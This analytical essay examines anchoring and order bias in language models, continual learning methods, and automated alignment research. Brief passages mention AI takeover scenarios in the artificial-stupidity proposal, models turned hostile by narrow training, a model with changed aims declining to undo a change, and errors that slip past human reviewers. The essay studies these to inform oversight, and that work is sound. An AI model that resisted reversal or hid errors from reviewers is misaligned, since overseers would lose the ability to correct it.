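The third test is the best way to tell whether anchoring comes from human text or from a model's design. AlphaZero learned to play games without human examples, but it can't answer questions about cities or drugs. Researchers could instead train a language model on computer-generated text about an artificial world, with its own facts and probabilities but no human judgements. If that model also moved its estimates towards irrelevant numbers, it couldn't have copied the error from people. None of these studies includes such a model, so the cause of anchoring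 in language models is still unknown.

None of the studies covers the strongest models of autumn 2026, either. The newest models they name include Kraishan's models and Claude Opus 4.6, but most of the detailed results come from models released in 2024 or early 2025.

### Does the design make bias inevitable?

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, claim to prove that some biases are unavoidable in standard language models. These models use *causal masking*, which means that when they process a word, they can use the words before it but not those after it. Early words can therefore influence more of the processing than late ones.

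A model decides how much weight to give each earlier word by assigning *attention*. Let $A_{ij}^{(\ell)}$ be the attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$ in layer $\ell$ of the network. Wu and colleagues add up all the attention a position receives:

$$\Phi(j)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=j}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[A_{ij}^{(\ell)}\big]$$

In a one-layer model that spreads its attention evenly over three words, the first word receives $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13\approx1.83$, the second 0.83 and the third 0.33.

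They assume that attention is never negative and that at least one word attends to an earlier one. They also assume that the model uses causal masking and that its output depends on both the content and the position of the words.

They first claim that the total attention a word receives must decline from each position to the next. Their proof works only if later words give equal attention to the positions being compared. Suppose the second of three words attends only to itself, and the third divides its attention equally between itself and the second. The three words then receive totals of 1, 1.5 and 0.5, so the second receives the most. The first word can never receive less than the last, but the totals need not decline at every step between them.

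Their first theorem states that some change in the order of the input will change the model's output. This follows almost immediately from the assumption that position matters. The theorem doesn't show that early information has more influence, since a model that gave more weight to the latest information would also satisfy it. It also doesn't show that order matters where it shouldn't. A model has to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", but it could still treat a list of job candidates the same way in any order.

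According to the second theorem, a number placed before a question must influence the answer, even if it is irrelevant. The argument is that the model gives some attention to the number, so information about it must reach the answer. But later layers can discard that information. A model that gave the same answer to every question would satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and no number would affect its answer. The number could also push an estimate away from itself, which wouldn't be anchoring.

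Wu and colleagues estimate that an anchor typically contributes at least 3.2 nats of information. They describe this as a rough estimate, but it is more than four times the maximum possible in their experiments. Each question had two possible anchors, so an answer can't contain more than $\ln 2\approx0.69$ nats about which one the model saw.

The third theorem is about how much computation it takes to remove order effects by running the model on every possible order and averaging the results. With $n$ items this takes $n!$ runs, or 3,628,800 for ten items. The count is correct, but nobody needs the exact average. By the paper's formula, averaging over 100 random orders would typically leave an error of at most 0.05 in a probability, and 2,500 would leave at most 0.01. An engineer could also sort the items alphabetically before the model reads them. A single run would then give the same answer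 whatever order the user supplied, although names early in the alphabet might have an advantage.

The theorems offer a plausible reason why models that read from left to right might be prone to order effects, but they don't show that any particular bias must occur, so they don't justify the title. Wu and colleagues say the bias towards early information doesn't occur in models that can read in both directions.

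The paper's experiments are more informative. They tested 12 models, including GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3, by placing an irrelevant number in one of eight sentences before a question. Anchoring rates ranged from 38.4% to 51.2% in the six models with reported figures, and the number had less effect the later it appeared. This fits the paper's account of attention, but models might also behave this way if they had learned from human writing to give more weight to openings.

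They then tested 289 people. Those who saw an anchor before reading background information stayed closer to it than those who saw it afterwards. Wu and colleagues report an effect of 0.52 standard deviations, within the 0.35 to 0.55 they had predicted. But the averages and test result they give imply an effect between 0.75 and 0.8, above that range.

The prediction also owed little to language models. Its formula was

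$$d=\kappa\,(1-e^{-\beta L})$$

With the value of $\beta$ they measured in the models and $L$ set to a human memory capacity of four items, the bracketed term is about 0.05. $\kappa$ must then be between about 7 and 11 to reach the predicted range, and they set it from earlier anchoring experiments on people. A simpler explanation for the result is that people who read the background first had already formed an estimate when the anchor appeared.

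In another experiment, 175 people made estimates while remembering a two-digit or six-digit number. Remembering the longer number made the order of information matter more. Order had a smaller effect on people with better working memory (0.24 standard deviations in the top third, compared with 0.61 in the bottom third). This suggests that the human bias comes partly from a limit on how much people can hold in mind. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, language models don't have that limit, so the same error may have different causes in people and machines.

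## Whether a designed mind could escape the trade-offs

People can hold only about seven items in mind at once, but engineers can give a computer as much working memory as they can afford. Some human trade-offs depend on limits like this, so a designed mind without those limits could escape those trade-offs.

### How a machine's limits differ

Fabi and Hagendorff (2022), in *Why we need biased AI*, list three limits on human intelligence, drawn from Griffiths: people have only a lifetime in which to gather data, a fixed amount of brain to compute with, and no way to transfer what they know directly into another brain. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, compare nerve cells, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with an ordinary processor, which runs through about 2 billion cycles in the same time. The comparison exaggerates the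 machine's advantage, because a brain does far more things at once.

In the table, a constraint is shared if it limits both kinds of mind, relaxed if it limits the machine less, and new if only the machine has it.

| Constraint | Brain | Machine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Depends on what the body can eat | Depends on how much electricity its owners will buy | Relaxed |
| Time | Slow signals, many at once | Signals millions of times faster | Relaxed |
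| Data | One lifetime of experience | GPT-3's training text would take 5,000 years to read aloud, but rare events are still rare | Relaxed for text, shared for rare events |
| Copying | Can only explain or demonstrate what it knows | Exact copies, which also copy every error | Relaxed, with a new risk of identical errors |
| Undoing a change | Cannot return to an earlier state | Can return to a saved copy | Relaxed |
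| Inspecting and editing | Hard to observe and dangerous to alter | Engineers can read and change every number, but don't know what most of them do | Partly relaxed |

### Thinking longer and using exact tools

A language model can use more computation on a question by writing out longer reasoning, or by answering several times and comparing the results. This eases the trade-off between speed and accuracy, but it takes more time and electricity, and it helps only if the model uses the extra steps well.

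Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, trained a reasoning model on medical questions with short answers. Its average response shrank from 4,612 tokens to 3,273, and its accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%. A different training method raised its accuracy to 43.7% with an average of 4,180 tokens, still fewer than before training. So longer reasoning isn't always better. Kraishan's models also didn't become less biased when they reasoned more.

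A machine can also hand calculations to an exact tool. In the disease problem, a short program given three numbers returns 2% every time. This eases the trade-off between accuracy and effort, but the machine must still recognize what kind of problem it has and enter the right numbers. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that Shenfeld and colleagues tested, chose the correct tool and settings in only 42% of cases.

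Larger models probably choose better, but they can still ignore a result they have calculated, as GPT-4 did when it calculated the best newspaper order and then changed it. A designer could prevent this by letting the program place the order directly. The program would then order 80 papers even when a strike had closed the station, unless it had been written to account for strikes.

### Freezing the weights

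Most language models have frozen weights, which keep them stable and protect them from catastrophic forgetting and further loss of plasticity. They still have some plasticity because new facts can go into the *context*, the text a model can read while it answers, or into an external memory that a program searches for relevant pages.

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares a frozen model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the distant past but cannot form new long-term memories. Such a patient can manage quite well with a notebook if he can find the right page.

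Shenfeld and colleagues tested how well a notebook works by using Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened after their model was trained. They asked direct questions about the articles and indirect ones, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid in 2025.

| Method | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights, with the right article supplied | 91% | 100% |
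| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Training on questions and answers about them | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation, their own training method | 89% | 98% |

The frozen model did best, but the researchers always gave it the right article. A real search would sometimes find the wrong one, and a model with high confidence in a wrong answer may not search at all.

Long contexts also cause trouble. When Behrouz and colleagues hid a random code in a text, a model with the standard design found it 78% of the time when the text was about 4,000 tokens long, but only 40.8% when it was four times as long. The largest models may do much better. But notes are more useful for facts than for skills such as playing the violin.

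### Going back to a saved copy

Engineers can save a model before they change it and return to the saved copy if the change goes badly. This eases the conflict between improving a mind and keeping its aims. If training on a narrow task makes a model broadly hostile, as in emergent misalignment, engineers can discard that version.

Storing an earlier copy of a model is inexpensive, but going back to it also erases anything useful the model has learned since. Engineers can instead use the saved copy as a teacher to restore the current model's lost abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues tried a method of this kind, and it restored only some of those abilities.

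Someone also has to notice the damage. A developer who compares each version only with the previous one might accept ten successive drops of 3 points, each too small to worry about, and lose 30 points in all. Comparing the latest version with the first would reveal the loss, but only for abilities that somebody tests. The machine shouldn't decide alone whether to undo a change, because if its aims have changed, it will judge the change by its new aims and may see no reason to go back.

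### Many specialized copies

Kruel thought a general mind must do each task less well than a specialist. Engineers can partly avoid this by training separate copies for medicine, law and other fields, much as DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game. But they then have to train and store every copy, and build a way to send each question to the right one.

Suppose a generalist answers 88% of questions correctly, the right specialist 95%, and the wrong specialist 40%. If a share $r$ of questions go to the right specialist, the specialists do better overall when

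$$0.95r+0.40(1-r)>0.88$$

which requires $r$ to be above about 87%. Many questions also belong to more than one field, such as whether an employer must pay for an injured worker's surgery.

Copies can check each other's work too, but this helps only when they make different mistakes. Let the random error in each copy's estimate have variance $\sigma^2$, and let the errors of any two copies have correlation $\rho$. The average of $n$ estimates then has variance

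$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If the copies' errors are uncorrelated, averaging the answers of 100 copies reduces the variance to 1% of a single copy's. If the correlation between their errors, $\rho$, is 0.5, at least half the variance remains however many copies there are. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that every copy shares. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warns that AI systems with the same weights, data and training may make more correlated errors than people do.

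### Learning new things without overwriting old ones

Researchers have tried to stop networks from forgetting old skills by reviewing old data, penalizing harmful changes, and giving each task its own weights. None of these methods lets a single network keep learning new skills. *From Weights to Features* (2026) points out that a successful method must keep the network able to learn as well as prevent forgetting.

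Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, gave a language model a memory with a million slots, of which it uses only a few for each token. When the model learns something new, their method changes only the slots that matter for the new material and are rarely used for anything else. Each slot $i$ gets the score

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\times\log\frac{|B|+1}{b_i+1}$$

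where $c(i)$ is how often the model uses the slot for the new material, $|B|$ is the number of batches of ordinary text in a reference set, and $b_i$ is how many of those batches use the slot. Suppose there are 1,000 batches and a slot accounts for 2% of the use on a new fact. If only 9 batches use it, it scores about 0.09. If all of them do, it scores zero, so the method leaves it alone.

Lin and colleagues taught models 1,000 facts and then tested them on older knowledge. Scores fell by 89% when training could change every weight, by 71% with a popular method that trains a small set of added weights, and by 11% with the new method, which learned at least as much. The network with the memory stored about a billion extra numbers, but it still forgot badly when training changed every slot it used, so the extra space doesn't explain the whole improvement.

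Much of the forgetting in ordinary training therefore counts as a bug rather than a trade-off, provided the extra storage doesn't matter. The experiments used a fairly small model and covered only factual questions. With most of the methods, settings that increased learning also increased forgetting. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) tries another way of choosing slots and still finds a trade-off that varies with the task.

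Self-distillation, the method Shenfeld and colleagues propose, works on skills as well as facts. The same model serves as the teacher, which is given a question and an expert's answer, and as the student, which is given only the question. The student writes a response, and training makes its probabilities for each token more like the teacher's. Because the teacher is the same model with the expert's answer in its input, matching it takes smaller changes than matching an expert with a different style would.

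A model trained by self-distillation learned to answer chemistry questions, choose software tools and reason about medical cases, and kept each skill as it learned the next. With ordinary training, each skill declined once training on the next began. But self-distillation took about four times as long and did not prevent all loss of older abilities. It worked worse than ordinary training on a 3-billion-weight model, which was too weak to make good use of the hints the method provides. It also had trouble teaching a model to reason step by step if the model didn't already do so. The method protects old abilities by keeping the model close to what it already does, so it is less suited to teaching skills that require a big change.

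Behrouz and colleagues designed a network called Hope, in which some parts update often and others rarely. It learned new categories of text more accurately than the methods they compared it with, including elastic weight consolidation. When they made its slowest memory update more often, it adapted faster but performed worse. The main version of Hope also found a code hidden in the longest texts only 24.8% of the time, compared with 40.8% for the standard design.

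Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, looked for the trade-off inside ten language models by measuring how well each model's internal features separated different categories of text. In all 150 combinations of model and measurement, greater gains on new tasks went with greater losses on old ones, with an average correlation of −0.74.

Part of this could come from the way they calculated gains and losses. If $a_{t,i}$ is the score on task $i$ after training on task $t$, and $T$ is the last task, they averaged

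$$\text{retention}=a_{T,i}-a_{i,i}\qquad\text{gain}=a_{i,i}-a_{i-1,i}$$

The score $a_{i,i}$ is added in the formula for gain and subtracted in the one for retention, so a lucky result would raise the first and lower the second. But when Kim and colleagues applied the same formulas to the models' actual answers, they found no consistent relationship between gain and retention, which suggests that the arithmetic may not fully explain the trade-off.

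They also found that much of the apparent forgetting was reversible, because most of the knowledge was still in the network. Retraining only the output layer, which turns a network's internal features into answers, recovered about three quarters of what ordinary training had lost, and 96% to 99% with methods that reviewed or imitated earlier learning. But they retuned the output layer before testing each task, so these figures measure what was recoverable, not how well the models would have done unaided.

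### Training specific flaws away

If engineers can fix a flaw in a finished model without making anything else worse, the flaw was a bug. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and two colleagues released *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study of ten flaws in language models. A later version has the more cautious title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

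The researchers in the title are AI agents that run on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Five agents worked on each flaw for up to 48 hours. Each one read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour and saw its score before trying again. A separate program measured the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

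$$\frac{\text{new score}-\text{old score}}{1-\text{old score}}$$

For example, a model that improved from 60% to 90% would have closed 75% of the gap to 100%. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the flaw. These methods also improved scores on tests the agents had never seen, and worked on larger models.

Two of the ten flaws, sycophancy and answering confidently without knowing, are close to human biases. The others include deception and obeying harmful requests. The study didn't cover anchoring or base-rate neglect, so it shows that engineers can reduce some specific flaws, but not that they can reduce any flaw.

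Chen and colleagues checked for side effects with tests of general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. General knowledge scores held steady or improved after eight of the ten fixes, and mathematics scores after seven. But scores for following instructions fell after all ten, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, because the tests were too small to detect losses below about 11 to 13 points. The researchers say the check can rule out a collapse in abilities but can't show that they are unchanged.

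All ten results were drops, which is hard to dismiss. If the fixes had no effect and the results were independent, this would happen about once in 1,000 times. The results weren't fully independent, since the tests used the same 200 prompts for every model and some fixes started from the same model. Even so, Anthropic's claim that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities" goes beyond this evidence, though Anthropic also acknowledges that unmeasured abilities may have suffered.

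These losses don't prove that the flaws were trade-offs. The agents were not rewarded for preserving abilities beyond the minimum needed to pass, so they had little reason to look for fixes without side effects. A better test would reward them for both fixing the flaws and preserving other abilities, and would use many more questions.

Fixing one flaw can also worsen another. So when Chen and colleagues had a weaker Claude model repair an early version of Opus 4.8, they made it work on all ten flaws together and rejected fixes that made any of them significantly worse. After 60 hours, the weaker model had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. They didn't check whether the improvement would survive extensive further training.

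The agents also tended to propose similar ideas. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used the same basic technique. Requiring more original ideas produced a much better fix for power-seeking but a worse one for sycophancy, as measured in a separate test that simulated conversations.

### Putting human limits back in

Trazzi and Yampolskiy want to give machines human flaws on purpose, hoping to make a general AI safer by keeping it no more capable than a person. They would limit its speed and memory, and they consider more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe, partly because the AI could then store most of Wikipedia. They would also add biases. For example, an AI that was bad at planning might fail to plan a takeover, and one that preferred the status quo might avoid drastic actions.

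They admit that their proposal has serious shortcomings. It assumes that the first general AI will imitate the brain, and it offers no way to build a safe AI that is smarter than people. Preventing the AI from improving itself could be very hard. A machine with such tight limits also might not be generally intelligent. That worry seems reasonable, since a model with 72 billion weights takes up about 144 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

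Biases meant to make an AI safer could also make it more dangerous. Trazzi and Yampolskiy expect confirmation bias to strengthen an AI's belief that it should help people, but it would strengthen a harmful belief just as well. People who plan badly often start projects they should have avoided, so an overconfident AI might attempt a takeover that a better planner would have rejected. Designers who want caution could instead raise the AI's threshold for drastic actions, as McKay and Efferson's distinction between belief and behaviour suggests.

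Fabi and Hagendorff want biased machines for nearly the opposite reason. They think human biases could make AI more accurate when data are scarce or the world is changing. They cite a simple rule, based on recent cases, that predicted flu better than a Google system with 45 variables drawn from 50 million search queries. They also cite a spam filter that performed better on small datasets after researchers added two human habits, one of which is to assume that "if A, then B" also means "if B, then A".

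They accept that machines with plenty of data and computing power probably wouldn't benefit from human shortcuts in stable conditions, and that nobody yet knows how best to combine these shortcuts with neural networks. Their examples show the value of good assumptions, but those assumptions don't have to be human. Parpart and colleagues' intermediate methods also beat simple rules of this kind.

A shortcut can also fail without warning. Fabi and Hagendorff describe a network that diagnosed X-rays by recognizing a metal marker used at a particular hospital. They argue that this shortcut suited the network's training images, and they blame the people who chose those images. But the shortcut was useless for patients at a new hospital.

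### Outgrowing errors or exchanging them

The best reason to think designed minds would easily escape human errors is that their makers need to solve each problem only once. A parent who learns to check base rates can't pass the habit directly to a child, but engineers can copy a fix into every machine. They can also try hundreds of fixes, keep the best, and restore a saved copy whenever one fails.

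Repairing flaws this way could also be cheap. An automated researcher cost Chen and colleagues about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they paid human researchers. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea, although the humans could not test and revise theirs. If the agents improve along with the machines they repair, well-understood flaws could disappear quickly.

A designed mind may exchange human errors for different ones, because its makers can repair only the flaws they find. If a machine makes 100 kinds of error and its makers detect and fix the 50 they can, the machine will be much better, but they won't be able to detect any of the errors that remain. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that safety research done by AI could look convincing while containing critical mistakes. According to UK AISI, training can favour the mistakes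 that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and these may not resemble human mistakes.

Identical copies would make such errors more dangerous. When one doctor misreads a test, a colleague may notice, but copies of the same model could all misread it in the same way, for every patient in the country.

A machine has exchanged human errors for others only if its repairs or design introduced errors that people don't make, or make less often. Hidden errors that were there all along don't count. The drops in following instructions suggest that repairs sometimes introduce new errors, and a model that changes its answer when someone reorders the options may be an example of design doing so. To find out whether a particular machine had stopped making human errors or exchanged them for others, people who had no part in repairing it would need to give it and a group of humans the same unfamiliar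 problems and count every kind of mistake.
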